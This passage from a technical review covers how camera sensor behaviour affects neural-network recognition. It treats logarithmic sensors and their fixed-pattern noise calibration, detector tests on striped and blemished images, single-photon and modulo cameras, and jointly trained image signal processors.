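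Kotseruba and Tsotsos also compared photographs of the same scene taken with different combinations of settings but the same overall brightness, many of which people can barely tell apart. For each group of these photographs, they divided the standard deviation of the model's score by its mean, and counted the groups where the result exceeded 1. A classifier is either right or wrong on each photograph, so this happens roughly when it is right on some of them but on fewer than half. The share of groups exceeded 20% for some classifiers and was nearly 10% even for the top five. This understates how often answers change, because it leaves out groups where a model was right most of the time but not always. Ordinary noise may be part of the cause. ISO ran from 100 to 6,400, so two equally bright photographs under the same lamp can differ by a factor of 64 in the light they collected, and by a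 factor of 8 in signal-to-noise ratio where shot noise dominates.

For comparison, 43 people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, then answered questions about what the objects were and how many there were. They averaged 66%, which four of the 13 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images in words) matched or beat. On well-exposed photographs, people scored 89%, against 80% for the best model, and they also did better than nearly all the models on overexposed ones. But on very dark photographs people could only guess, while some models could still work out an answer. The models were small open ones, mostly from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

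SNAP used one camera, and its scenes had even light and a plain background, which made them easy to expose automatically. The other benchmarks used screens and prints, which have a limited range of brightness. None of these large tests includes a lamp shining into the lens or a dark object beside a bright sky. The closest is the backlit condition in the pilot by Yuan and colleagues, which used four toy-sized objects.

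## Logarithmic sensors and fixed-pattern noise

ImageNet-ES and SNAP used ordinary cameras, so every photograph depended on a choice of exposure. A logarithmic sensor largely avoids that choice because its range of about 120 dB, or a million to one, lets a single frame capture both a headlight and the dark road beside it. But Li (2012) explains in *Real-Time Processing for Logarithmic CMOS Image Sensors* that these sensors have strong fixed-pattern noise, which is hard to correct efficiently.

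### How a logarithmic pixel responds

In the usual design, the current from the photodiode flows through a transistor that operates at very low current. There the voltage across the transistor grows with the logarithm of the current. The pixel reports this voltage continuously instead of collecting charge, so it has no well to fill. Engineers commonly model the output as

y = a + b ln(c + x)

where x is the light, a is an offset, b is the gain, and c stands for the pixel's dark current, expressed as an amount of light. When x is much larger than c, every tenfold increase in light adds the same voltage. For a simple circuit at room temperature, this is about 60 millivolts.

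A brightness range of a million to one then occupies only 360 millivolts. An 8-bit converter divides that span into 256 levels, so neighbouring levels differ by about 5.5% in brightness, in both deep shade and full sun. A linear converter would need 20 bits to cover the same range, and its darkest steps would still be very coarse.

The logarithm also keeps contrast constant as the lighting changes. A surface that reflects twice as much light as its neighbour gives a reading 18 millivolts higher, whether the scene is under cloud or midday sun. In a linear image, this difference grows and shrinks with the illumination. The constant difference ought to help a vision network, because the same edge would look the same in its input under different lighting.

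However, a, b and c differ from pixel to pixel because no two transistors or photodiodes are identical. Since 60 millivolts represent a factor of 10 in brightness, a pixel whose offset is 6 millivolts too high makes a surface appear 26% brighter than it is (10 to the power 0.1 is 1.26). The error is a third of the 18-millivolt edge. A constant offset on a linear sensor matters mainly in the dark, but on a logarithmic sensor it acts like a difference in sensitivity and changes every brightness by the same percentage. For comparison, the linear sensor of Takayanagi and colleagues had sensitivity differences of at most 0.5%.

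The same 6-millivolt error distorts brightness more in dim light, where the response curve flattens. At x = c it would make a surface appear 52% too bright, and at a tenth of that light, almost four times too bright. Gain errors add to the distortion. If two pixels agree at the dark end of the range but their gains differ by 1%, they disagree by 3.6 millivolts at the bright end, or about 15% in brightness. *Simplified Fixed Pattern Noise Correction & Image Display* (Otim, 2007) reports that the uncorrected pattern makes individual pixels appear up to 100 times brighter than they should.

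Many linear sensors cancel their offsets in the circuit by reading each pixel twice, once just after a reset, and subtracting. Li, Mahmoodi and Joseph (2015) point out in *Using Polynomials to Simplify Fixed Pattern Noise and Photometric Correction* that this works less well for logarithmic pixels, and that such analogue methods don't correct gain errors. Subtracting a stored dark frame doesn't correct them either, because the correction has to vary with the light as well as with the pixel.

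### Calibrating every pixel

The direct method is to photograph a uniform surface at several light levels, fit a, b and c for each pixel, and then invert the formula:

x = exp((y − a) / b) − c

This takes at least three light levels and, in practice, many more. The camera must also compute an exponential for every pixel of every frame, and the formula has to suit the circuit. Li and colleagues replaced it with polynomials:

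1. They showed a small logarithmic sensor, 48 by 64 pixels, a uniform surface at 22 brightness levels spanning more than 120 dB, and averaged 48 frames at each level to suppress random noise.
2. At each level they took the average response of all the pixels as the ideal response.
3. For each pixel, they fitted a polynomial that converts the pixel's own response into the ideal one.
4. In use, the camera evaluates each pixel's polynomial, and a single table shared by all pixels converts the results into brightness.

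The method works because the pixels respond to light similarly. Each pixel's response is a strongly curved function of the light, but plotted against the average response it is nearly a straight line, so a low-degree polynomial can describe the difference. Steps 1 to 3 require only that the surface be uniform, and its brightness needs to be known only for the shared table.

Correction with cubic polynomials left a fixed pattern about as large as the random noise in a single frame, at every light level. Fitting a, b and c directly worked about as well. Quadratic polynomials left more of the pattern but still produced satisfactory video, and the researchers ran them at 30 frames per second on a desktop computer. In integer arithmetic, the quadratic version needs 24 bits of stored coefficients per pixel and the cubic version needs 40. For a two-megapixel camera, the processor would have to read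 6 or 10 megabytes of coefficients for every frame, but it would do only two or three multiplications per pixel.

Reducing fixed-pattern noise to the level of the random noise is a sensible target for single pictures, but the amount of pattern this allows depends on the sensor. Li and colleagues mention an earlier design that also met the target with 24 bits per pixel, but its random noise relative to the signal was 3.5 times higher than theirs, so the pattern it left could be larger too. The target is also less adequate when software averages frames, because averaging reduces the random noise but not the pattern. If the two are equal in a single frame, averaging 100 frames would reduce the total noise by only 29%.

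### Temperature drift and photovoltaic pixels

The polynomials contain no term for temperature, which affects all three parameters of the pixel. The gain rises in proportion to absolute temperature. Dark current changes much faster, doubling about every 5 to 10 °C (Abarca and Theuwissen, 2023, *A CMOS Image Sensor Dark Current Compensation Using In-Pixel Temperature Sensors*). If a camera behind a windscreen warmed by 40 °C, its dark current would rise by a factor of 16 to 256. In a logarithmic pixel, c would rise by the same factor, and the range would lose 24 to 48 dB at its dark end.

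Engineers can include temperature in the calibration. *Temperature Dependence of Fixed Pattern Noise in Logarithmic CMOS Image Sensors* (Joseph and Collins, 2009) describes a method that uses the sensor's own pixels to account for temperature. The average response of all pixels in darkness depends only on temperature, so the camera can close its aperture from time to time, measure that average, and predict the fixed pattern. The calibration needs uniform images at several temperatures as well as several light levels. In simulation and with a commercial logarithmic camera, the method left a smaller error than a related method that ignored temperature.

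Measuring the temperature alone doesn't solve the problem, because pixels differ in how much dark current they produce. Theuwissen and a co-author turned some of a linear sensor's pixels into thermometers. With the readings, they could compensate for 95% of the dark current but at most 13% of its variation between pixels (DSNU), and both figures assume that temperature differences across the chip are the cause.

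Another approach is to operate the pixel's photodiode like a solar cell. When the photodiode delivers no current to a circuit, it develops a voltage that is logarithmic in light intensity. The pixel then needs no transistor to compute the logarithm, which removes one source of mismatch. Ni, Zhu and Arion (2011), in *A 768x576 Logarithmic Image Sensor with Photodiode in Solar Cell mode*, reported very low fixed-pattern noise, no image lag and a range of more than 120 dB for such a sensor. All three worked for New Imaging Technologies, the company behind the design, so an independent measurement would be stronger evidence. The sensor also still needs some calibration, because the voltage of an illuminated diode depends on its temperature.

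### How a fixed pattern could mislead a network

There is little direct evidence of how fixed-pattern noise affects recognition, and most predictions of harm come from reasoning about how networks process images.

If a fixed pattern hides an object from a detector, it may keep hiding it for as long as the object stays in the same part of the image. By contrast, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame because of random noise may well find them in the next. A moving camera reduces the problem because the scene shifts across the pattern, but a car travelling at a constant distance ahead of the camera can occupy the same pixels for minutes.

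The shape of the pattern also matters. In many sensors, all the pixels in a column share an amplifier, and differences between amplifiers produce vertical stripes. Some filters in the first layer of a convolutional network respond to vertical edges by adding up differences between neighbouring columns. Independent pixel errors partly cancel in this sum, while errors shared by a whole column add up in full. For a filter h pixels high, column errors therefore produce a response √h times as strong as independent errors of the same size. ResNet-50's first filters are 7 pixels high, which gives a factor of about 2.6. Filters for horizontal edges would hardly respond to the stripes. This calculation covers only the first layer, and later layers could learn to ignore perfectly straight edges that run from top to bottom of the image.

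A network may also learn the pattern of one sensor. Forensic analysts can match photographs to individual cameras by the sensor's sensitivity pattern (PRNU), so the information is present even in finished pictures. If a company fine-tunes a detector on images from one prototype, the network could learn to rely on that unit's stripes. For example, if the prototype took most of its pictures of cyclists on one test track, the pattern might become a weak cue for "cyclist". The detector would then score well on new images from the prototype but worse on images from other production cameras. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which makes it harder for them to memorise an offset for each pixel, but they can still learn stripes and repeated textures. Testing on cameras that supplied no training images would expose the problem.

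### Experiments with detectors

The most direct measurement comes from thermal cameras, which are prone to stripes. *ASCNet* (2024) introduced a network of the same name that removes stripes from infrared images. The paper collected 100 thermal images of drones with real stripes from an uncooled camera and ran three detectors for small infrared targets on them before and after cleaning.

| Detector | Targets found, striped (%) | Targets found, cleaned (%) | False pixels per million, striped | False pixels per million, cleaned |
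|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 78.0 | 80.0 | 1.648 | 1.631 |
| RDIAN | 78.7 | 81.5 | 0.456 | 0.435 |
| DNA-Net | 86.5 | 89.4 | 1.381 | 1.236 |

All three detectors found more drones and raised fewer false alarms after cleaning. The gain of two to three points is modest, although for DNA-Net it removes about a fifth of the misses. It amounts to only two to nine more drones per detector, depending on whether each image contains one drone or three. The experiment cannot measure how much the stripes had worsened detection, because the scenes have no stripe-free version. Some of the gain may come from reducing random noise along with the stripes. A distant drone covers only a few pixels and can resemble a defect, so results for large objects such as nearby cars might differ.

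A study of dirt on the sensor suggests that they would. In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) simulated the shadows that trapped dust casts on the pixels. They fine-tuned YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on clean driving images and tested it on images with dark spots 5 to 50 pixels across. A dust shadow, like PRNU, multiplies the light by a fixed factor at a fixed place, but it is larger and smoother.

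When the spots lay at random positions and covered 1% of the image, with the centre of each spot 90% darker, mAP changed by at most 0.3% and the share of missed objects rose by 0.4 to 1.2%. The worst-case test put a spot on every object. Spots up to 10 pixels wide still had no noticeable effect, and neither did 50-pixel spots that dimmed the image by only 10%. The largest and darkest spots raised the miss rate by 12.8 percentage points, which for cars would mean missing about 43% instead of 30%. Nearly all of this increase came from smaller objects. For the largest quarter of objects, the miss rate rose by no more than about one point.

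A 10% dimming is 20 times the sensitivity variation of a good linear sensor, so smooth, mild PRNU probably matters little to a detector of this kind. The result doesn't extend to stripes or pixel-sized errors, which have sharp edges. Augustine and colleagues also tested single frames and calculated that a spot on every object at once is practically impossible. The more realistic danger over a long drive is one dark spot on one distant vehicle for many frames in a row, which their test doesn't measure.

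Stronger patterns can stop a detector from finding anything. *CLEAR-IR* (2025) deals with infrared cameras that light the scene with their own emitter, which leaves a visible pattern in the image. YOLOv26, a later relative of YOLOv5 with no infrared training, found no objects in the raw images. After a network removed the pattern and noise, the same detector found and tracked objects, though it mistook some traffic cones for bottles and a storage cabinet for a refrigerator. The cleaned images were still greyscale infrared, so unfamiliar colours alone can't explain the failure on the raw ones. However, the pattern came from the emitter, not the sensor, and the comparison consists of example images without scores.

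None of these experiments uses a logarithmic sensor or adds a controlled amount of DSNU or PRNU to a detector's input. Automotive researchers have given the question little priority. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors*, for example, identifies 30 sources of disturbance in car cameras but tests neural networks on only two of them, obstructed views and windscreen distortion.

### Calibration, simulated patterns and learned removal

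Thermal cameras have the longest history of fixed-pattern noise that drifts out of calibration. Most inexpensive ones use microbolometers, tiny resistors whose resistance changes as infrared radiation warms them. The camera's own heat also affects them, so the pattern drifts slowly, as *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) describes. Many of these cameras close an internal shutter every few minutes to take a fresh reference image, which interrupts the video.

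Under stable conditions, a simple correction can remove much of the fixed-pattern noise. *Development and Performance of an Instrumentation Laboratory for Infrared Medical Imaging* (2026) reports visible column patterns when a thermal camera viewed a sheet of black-painted paper. Correcting each row and column by a factor reduced the spread between pixels to at most 0.045 °C. A laboratory can repeat this measurement as needed, but a carmaker would have to calibrate every unit over its whole temperature range. In *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) consider calibration impractical for unknown devices in low-light photography with ordinary sensors. Careful calibration in that setting requires separate images for each gain setting and must account for exposure time, sensor temperature, aperture, lens and filter.

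Simulation can replace some of that work. In *Estimating temperatures with low-cost infrared cameras using deep neural networks*, Oz, Sochen and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of the pattern that accounts for the camera's own temperature, and trained a network on its output. From one image and the camera's temperature reading, the network estimated object temperatures with a mean error of 0.37 °C, on cameras usually accurate only to within 3 °C. ASCNet also learned from simulated patterns, which its developers made by distorting 270 clean images column by column, using cubic polynomials with random coefficients. This is the calibration model of Li and colleagues in reverse, with one polynomial per column instead of one per pixel.

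How closely the simulation should follow a real sensor depends on its purpose. Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, a paper on enhancing dark raw images, criticises simulators that describe a whole sensor with one set of noise values, and instead calibrates and imitates each pixel separately. This makes the training images more faithful to the calibrated camera, but a network trained on them could also learn that camera's noise pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues drew their noise settings at random from a wide range so that one denoiser could serve many cameras. For a detector that has to run on thousands of units, random patterns seem better because no single pattern recurs often enough for the network to learn it.

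Learned noise removal needs no calibration in use, but a single image limits what it can recover. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate the error in the camera's black level, one number for the whole image, and their method often matches denoisers made for a specific camera. Stripes are harder because an image of 640 by 480 pixels has 640 unknown column offsets, but each offset affects 480 pixels, so a network can still separate them from most scenes. In simulated tests with stripes, ASCNet reduced the typical error from about 6% of full scale to 1%. If every pixel has its own offset, there are 307,200 unknowns and only one reading for each. A network can then smooth the image or guess, but it can't tell a defective pixel from a distant drone without further information. Mohammadi and colleagues extend their method to full fixed patterns only as a proof of concept.

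When the camera moves, the scene shifts across the sensor but the fixed pattern doesn't, so the two can be separated using several frames. *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* uses this to estimate the scene and the camera's pattern jointly. Earlier methods of this type were sensitive to errors in aligning the frames, and alignment is harder in traffic because objects move independently of the camera.

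Removing fixed-pattern noise can also do harm. A network that erases vertical stripes may weaken lamp posts and fence rails, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found that denoising before classification raised the error on ImageNet-C. Training the detector on simulated patterns would avoid this step, but the networks trained on the simulations described here restore images rather than recognise objects. For a logarithmic sensor, calibration remains the safest starting point, because pixel errors can be far larger than the contrast of the objects and only measurements of the individual sensor can determine them all. Training with random patterns is better suited to the smaller errors that remain after calibration and drift with temperature.

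## Single-photon and modulo cameras

Like logarithmic sensors, single-photon and modulo cameras avoid abrupt saturation. A single-photon pixel counts individual photons and misses a growing share of them as the light gets brighter. A modulo pixel resets to zero when it is full and keeps collecting light. Both cameras produce images very different from the photographs used to train most networks.

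### How a single-photon pixel responds to light

The usual pixel in a single-photon camera is a single-photon avalanche diode (SPAD), a photodiode held at such a high voltage that one freed electron can start an avalanche of charge. The avalanche is itself a digital pulse, so the pixel adds practically no read noise. A circuit then stops the avalanche and recharges the pixel, which cannot detect another photon in the meantime. This dead time typically lasts 1 to 100 nanoseconds, according to Suonsivu, Salmela and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Simulation Pipeline for Passive Single-Photon Imaging*. (What Tesla calls a "photon count" comes from an ordinary sensor, not from SPADs.)

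Liu, Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues, in *Single-Photon Camera Guided Extreme Dynamic Range Imaging*, give the expected count as

count = qΦT / (1 + qΦτ)

where Φ is the number of photons arriving per second, q the fraction that the pixel can detect, T the exposure time and τ the dead time. In dim light the denominator is close to 1 and the response is linear. In very bright light the count approaches T/τ, the number of dead times that fit into the exposure. The table uses the values from their simulations: an exposure of 10 milliseconds for both pixels, a dead time of 150 nanoseconds, and a q of 0.25 for the SPAD and 0.75 for a conventional pixel that clips at 33,400 electrons.

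| Photons per second | Conventional pixel (electrons) | SPAD (counts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7,500 | 2,410 |
| 100 million | 33,400 (clipped) | 52,632 |
| 10 billion | 33,400 (clipped) | 66,489 |
| 1 trillion | 33,400 (clipped) | 66,665 |

The conventional pixel clips at about 4.5 million photons per second. At 10 billion, the SPAD's count is still rising, and one extra count corresponds to about 0.6% more light. At a trillion, one extra count corresponds to 56% more light, so the pixel can barely measure brightness.

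Software recovers the brightness by inverting the formula, which requires knowing the dead time accurately. At 10 billion photons per second, the pixel is ready to detect a photon for only 0.27% of the exposure, so if the software assumes a dead time 0.1% too long, it overestimates the brightness by 60%.

Many SPAD cameras divide the exposure into very short frames instead of outputting a running count. In each frame, a pixel records a 1 if it detected at least one photon and a 0 otherwise. If a pixel would detect λ photons per frame on average, the probability of a 1 is 1 − exp(−λ). Over 1,000 frames, an average of one photon per frame gives about 632 ones, and four times as much light gives about 982. The response again flattens gradually, but the data rate is high. A 512 by 512 pixel sensor recording 100,000 binary frames per second produces 26 gigabits per second.

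### Dark counts, hot pixels and uneven sensitivity

Shot noise affects a SPAD as it does any other pixel. Heat also triggers avalanches without light, producing false detections called dark counts. Their rate varies greatly between pixels. Suonsivu and colleagues measured a mean of 265 per second in one commercial sensor but a median of only 20, because a few "hot" pixels fire far more often than the rest. Other pixels, which they call "lazy", detect too little light. Hot and lazy pixels stay in the same places from frame to frame, so they form a fixed pattern much like the DSNU and PRNU of a conventional sensor. At most about 1% of detections also cause a second, false one shortly afterwards, when charge trapped during the avalanche escapes.

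A SPAD sensor with no read noise can still fail to detect most of the light. In one such sensor, only about 13% of each pixel's area is sensitive, and that area detects 44% of the photons that reach it at 500 nanometres. The sensor therefore detects about 6% of the light at that wavelength, although tiny lenses over the pixels can recover much of the loss.

In *Practical Noise Modeling for SPAD Intensity Imaging*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a SPAD camera of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They used dark frames at ten exposure times to fit a dark count rate and a constant number of false counts per frame for each pixel. Images of a uniform surface gave each pixel's relative sensitivity. They classed 3.1% of the pixels as bad and replaced each with the average of its good neighbours.

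They then tested the correction on 100 real images. The typical error, converted from decibels, fell from about 32% of full scale to 0.8%. Denoising networks trained with four other noise models left at least 1.9%. Calibration followed by a network left 0.5%. Omitting the sensitivity correction from this combination doubled the error, a larger effect than omitting either dark-count term.

The comparison somewhat favours calibration because the researchers also used their own sensitivity calibration to prepare the clean reference images. The model assumes a stable temperature, so a camera in a car would have the same drift problem as a logarithmic sensor.

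### Training on one scene at many light levels

Recognising an object can take far fewer photons than producing a clean picture of it. Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *One Photon, Many Worlds*, simulated handwritten digits with at most 0.01 photons per pixel in each binary frame. At that level, the brightest pixels need about 100 frames to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and about 10,000 to reach 10. But the digit was identifiable after 20 to 50 frames, when even the brightest pixels had detected at most half a photon on average. Recovering fine detail took about 1,000 frames.

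With so few photons, many different scenes could have produced the same frame. Lee and colleagues point out that a denoising network trained to minimise mean squared error therefore outputs a blurred average of the possible scenes. A classifier that depends on the denoised image then receives a blurred input.

In 2021, Goyal and Gupta, in *Photon-Starved Scene Inference using Single Photon Cameras*, proposed a training method that doesn't require a clean picture as an intermediate step:

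1. From each clean training photograph, they simulated binary frames and added them up in groups of different sizes, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The result is the same scene at five light levels.
2. One network, a ResNet-18, processed all five versions in the same training step.
3. The training penalised wrong labels and also the squared distance between the network's internal features for different versions of the same scene.

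An earlier method, student-teacher learning, pulled the features of noisy images directly towards those of clean ones. Goyal and Gupta reasoned that an image with a tenth of a photon per pixel has too little in common with a clean one for this to work well. With intermediate photon levels, each noisy image has a neighbour that is only slightly cleaner. Accuracy rose with the number of levels and stopped improving at about five.

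They tested the method on 200 bird species and 196 types of car, then repeated the bird experiment with a real SPAD camera. They displayed photographs of 122 species on a monitor and used the camera to capture separate training and test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Joint denoising" is a denoiser and classifier trained together.

| Test images | Photons per pixel | Joint denoising | Student-teacher | Many light levels |
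|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, simulated | 0.11 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 42.4 |
| Birds, simulated | 1.07 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 58.7 |
| Cars, simulated | 0.11 | 34.5 | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| Cars, simulated | 1.07 | 65.8 | 73.5 | 79.0 |
| Birds, real camera | 0.13 | 13.3 | 17.5 | 21.8 |
| Birds, real camera | 1.02 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 35.8 |
| Birds, real camera | 2.03 | 24.9 | 29.8 | 39.1 |

On simulated images, training across light levels was almost as accurate with 0.11 photons per pixel as joint denoising was with ten times as many. The methods ranked the same on real images, but accuracy was much lower, even though there were fewer species to tell apart. Goyal and Gupta attribute the lower accuracy to the camera's lower resolution and lack of colour. They had already located hot pixels in an image of a black scene and filled them in from neighbouring pixels.

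The method does not require SPADs, since it needs only versions of a scene at known noise levels. However, the network and camera are now old, and the experiment covers only static images in dim light. Goyal and Gupta suggested extending the method to very bright scenes but did not test this.

### Simulating single-photon images

SPAD cameras are expensive and labelled images from them are scarce, so most training data have to come from simulation. Goyal and Gupta's simulation included only random photon arrival and dark counts. Suonsivu and colleagues model the sensor in more detail:

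1. They choose a light level and convert each pixel of an ordinary image into an expected number of photons per second.
2. For each pixel they draw a random number of photons with random arrival times, which produces the shot noise.
3. They delete the photons that the pixel would fail to detect.
4. They add dark counts at a rate specific to each pixel, and occasional false detections after real ones.
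5. For a binary camera they sort the detections into frames. For a camera that records the time of every photon, they remove those that fall within a dead time.

To check the simulator, they exposed a commercial sensor to uniform light. In dim green light, its pixels detected photons in 470 of 10,000 frames on average, compared with 457 in the simulation. In brighter light, the averages were 9,715 for the sensor and 9,740 for the simulation. The response is almost flat at that level, so this small difference in counts corresponds to a difference of about 2.6% in brightness. The simulation also assumed that all pixels were equally sensitive, so it produced no lazy pixels.

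The researchers then trained LeNet, a small early network for reading digits, entirely on simulated images. To test it on real ones, they printed 256 handwritten digits on a chart and photographed it in dim light. The network scored 96.6% on the original files of these digits. A version trained only at the brightest simulated light level scored 91.8% on the brightest captures and 83.9% on the darkest. A version trained on all the simulated light levels scored 91.8% on the brightest captures and 90.9% on the darkest.

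Varying the light level in training thus nearly eliminated the loss in the dark, with no real training images. The remaining gap of about 5 points may come partly from hot pixels, because the network received uncorrected captures. Digits on a white chart are an easy test, though, so the result gives little indication of how well a detector trained this way would find pedestrians.

### The Noise Adapter: giving a network the noise level

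A network trained across light levels has to infer each image's noise level from the image itself. In *Noise-Aware Adaptation of Pre-trained Foundation Models for Single-photon Image Classification*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) supply the noise level directly. They worked with single-photon LiDAR, in which a laser sends out pulses and a SPAD records when photons return. The sensor builds a histogram of arrival times for each pixel, and software converts the histograms into a depth image.

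Wen and colleagues passed the depth images through CLIP, the image-and-caption model, without retraining it. From the histograms they computed two numbers for the whole image: the average number of detected photons per pixel, and the ratio of returning laser light to background light. A small network, the Noise Adapter, converts these into a value g between 0 and 1 for each of CLIP's output features v, and replaces the feature with

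v′ = v + g × v

A classifier then assigns the label. The formula is meant to give less weight to features that noise disturbs, but it can only multiply each feature by a factor between 1 and 2, so it can at most halve one feature's weight relative to another's. After training with 16 labelled images per class, features that varied more with noise tended to have lower values of g, but the correlation was weak (−0.34).

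The tests used 11 classes, including apples, boats and people, with about 33,000 simulated depth images and 4,400 real ones. With one labelled real image per class, the adapter reached 50.4% accuracy, about the same as other trainable adapters. Accuracy rose to 73.1% with four labels per class and 86.6% with 16. On average, the adapter was about 3% better than the best alternative. With two or four labels per class, it had no clear advantage on the noisiest quarter of the photon range, where an improvement would be most useful. Most of its mistakes with 16 labels per class came from badly distorted depth images, such as one in which a person's head was missing.

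The way the network receives the noise level also matters. When the researchers appended the two numbers to CLIP's features and trained a linear classifier, accuracy was lower than without them. All the scores may overstate accuracy on new scenes, because the real data include the same scene at several photon counts and the random split may have put captures of one scene into both the training and test sets.

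These gains do not carry over directly to ordinary images. Noise in a depth image produces wrong distances and holes rather than grain, and a camera without a laser has no ratio of laser light to background. The general idea still applies, since any camera could pass its exposure time and gain to a network. But those two numbers describe a high-contrast photograph poorly, because the sky may have thousands of times as many photons per pixel as the shadows. A version for such scenes would probably need a noise estimate for each region.

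### How a modulo camera wraps and unwraps brightness

A modulo pixel resets to zero when it reaches its maximum and continues to collect light. It doesn't record how many times it has reset. For a pixel with b bits, the recorded value is

y = x − 2ᵇ × floor(x / 2ᵇ)

where x is the true brightness and "floor" means rounding down, as in *Scale Equivariance Regularization and Feature Lifting in High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging* (2026). With 8 bits, the value wraps at 256. Software has to work out the missing multiples of 256, a step called unwrapping, by comparing neighbouring pixels. The table follows a row of six.

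| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True brightness | 200 | 240 | 290 | 350 | 300 | 250 |
| Ordinary 8-bit pixel | 200 | 240 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 250 |
| Modulo pixel | 200 | 240 | 34 | 94 | 44 | 250 |
| Modulo: change from previous pixel | | +40 | −206 | +60 | −50 | +206 |
| Change after correction | | +40 | +50 | +60 | −50 | −50 |

The software assumes that neighbouring pixels differ by less than half the range, here 128. It therefore treats a change of −206 as a wrap and adds 256 to get +50. Likewise, it subtracts 256 from a change of +206. Adding up the corrected changes from the first pixel restores the true values.

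The assumption fails at strong edges, such as the edge of a headlight at night. If a pixel of brightness 100 lies next to one of 400, the sensor records 100 and 144. The software treats the difference of 44 as an ordinary step and reconstructs 144 instead of 400. In *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging*, Monroy, Contreras and Bacca (2025) note that real scenes often break this assumption. Their method also compares differences of differences, which can stay within the limit when the simple differences do not.

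Shot noise also limits unwrapping, although papers often describe the range of a modulo sensor as unlimited in theory. Suppose 256 levels correspond to 10,000 electrons. At a thousand times that signal, shot noise alone would make about a quarter of pairs of neighbouring pixels differ by more than 128 levels, even on a uniform surface.

### Driving tests with simulated modulo images

Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a detector could use such images without retraining. They took 100 street scenes from KITTI, a standard collection of driving images, and multiplied the pixel values by 1.5 to 4. They clipped the result to simulate an ordinary camera and wrapped it to simulate a modulo camera. They then ran six sizes of the YOLOv10 detector on the clipped, wrapped, unwrapped and original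 images. The table shows the largest size's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in per cent.

| Brightness multiplied by | Clipped | Modulo, wrapped | Modulo, unwrapped | Original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44.9 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 42.2 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 35.4 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 43.9 | 48.1 | 62.3 |

The detector did much better on wrapped images than on clipped ones, although its training included no wrapped images. Wrapping adds false edges but keeps local detail, and it leaves pixels below the threshold unchanged. The benefit varied by detector. The smallest YOLOv10 scored only 1.5 points higher on wrapped images than on clipped ones at a factor of 4, and one middle-sized version scored the same on both.

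Unwrapping improved the score further but did not fully restore it. At a factor of 4, the limit of 128 levels corresponds to a step of 32 levels in the original image, and many outlines against the sky exceed that. In the companion paper by Monroy and colleagues, the improved unwrapping method scored 61.0% at a factor of 2, close to the 63.5% for the original images. At a factor of 3, it scored 55.9%, 0.4 points more than the wrapped images.

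These tests provide little evidence about high dynamic range. KITTI consists of finished 8-bit images, and multiplying them by 4 extends the scale by only 12 dB. Any region that was already saturated stays flat. The simulation also added no sensor noise. Above all, the clipped images represent a camera overexposing the whole scene by up to two stops. An ordinary camera with the right exposure would have produced the original image, which scored best. A fairer test would use scenes that no single exposure can capture and would let the ordinary camera adjust its exposure.

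The speed comparison has a similar weakness. With the largest detector, Contreras and colleagues report 79 milliseconds for capture, unwrapping and detection, compared with 136 milliseconds for a conventional high-dynamic-range image. The second figure is based on three exposures of 33 milliseconds each, but split-pixel sensors need only one exposure.

Modulo hardware exists, but it is at an early stage. In *High-Speed Full-Color HDR Imaging via Unwrapping Modulo-Encoded Spike Streams*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe earlier prototypes as slow and limited to greyscale, including one that ran at about one frame every two seconds. They reconfigured a spike camera, whose pixels send out pulses at a rate that follows the brightness. The camera adds up these pulses in wrapping counters over overlapping periods, so it can deliver frames more often than once per exposure. It captured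 1,000 colour frames per second and reduced the data rate from about 20 to 6 gigabits per second. Unwrapping takes about 0.27 seconds per frame, so one second of video needs about four and a half minutes of processing. A detector that worked directly on the wrapped frames would avoid this delay.

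## Dirty Pixels: training the image processing together with the network

Ordinary cameras, like the rarer single-photon and modulo cameras, produce output that has to be prepared for a network. An image signal processor (ISP) usually does this, but engineers normally tune ISPs to make pictures look good to people, and nobody looks at most of the pictures that a driving system processes. Engineers could instead treat the processing as the first part of the network and train both together. This may raise accuracy, but the system could then work less well with cameras other than the one that supplied the training images.

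Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues made an influential case for joint training in *Dirty Pixels* (first posted in 2017, published in 2021). They classified images taken in very dim light, where noise is severe and a standard ISP is least able to recover a clean picture.

### The noise model and the trainable ISP

Labelled raw images are scarce, so Diamond and colleagues simulated them from ImageNet photographs. On a scale where saturation is 1, their model gives each pixel the value

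y = α × Poisson(x / α) + Gaussian(σ)

and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Here x is the noise-free value after lens blur and the colour filter, σ is the read noise, and 1/α is the number of electrons at full scale. With α = 0.01, a white surface yields about 100 electrons and a dark one at x = 0.04 only about 4, so the dark surface varies by half its value. The researchers measured α and σ for phone cameras by photographing charts of grey patches at several gain settings. The model has no term for fixed-pattern noise, so the training images contain no stripes or hot pixels.

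The processing stage has to be differentiable, which means that the training procedure can calculate how a small change in any of its numbers would change the final error. It works as follows:

1. An Anscombe transform replaces each electron count n with 2√(n + 3/8). At 100 electrons, shot noise of 10 becomes about 1, and at 10,000 electrons, shot noise of 100 also becomes about 1. Bright and dark areas then have equally strong noise.
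2. The stage divides the image by its largest value and passes the resulting noise level to the next step as an extra input.
3. A small convolutional network proposes a correction to the full-colour image.
4. The stage compares the proposal with the sensor reading. Where the pixel measured a colour, it takes a weighted average of the two. The two colours that the pixel did not measure keep their proposed values.
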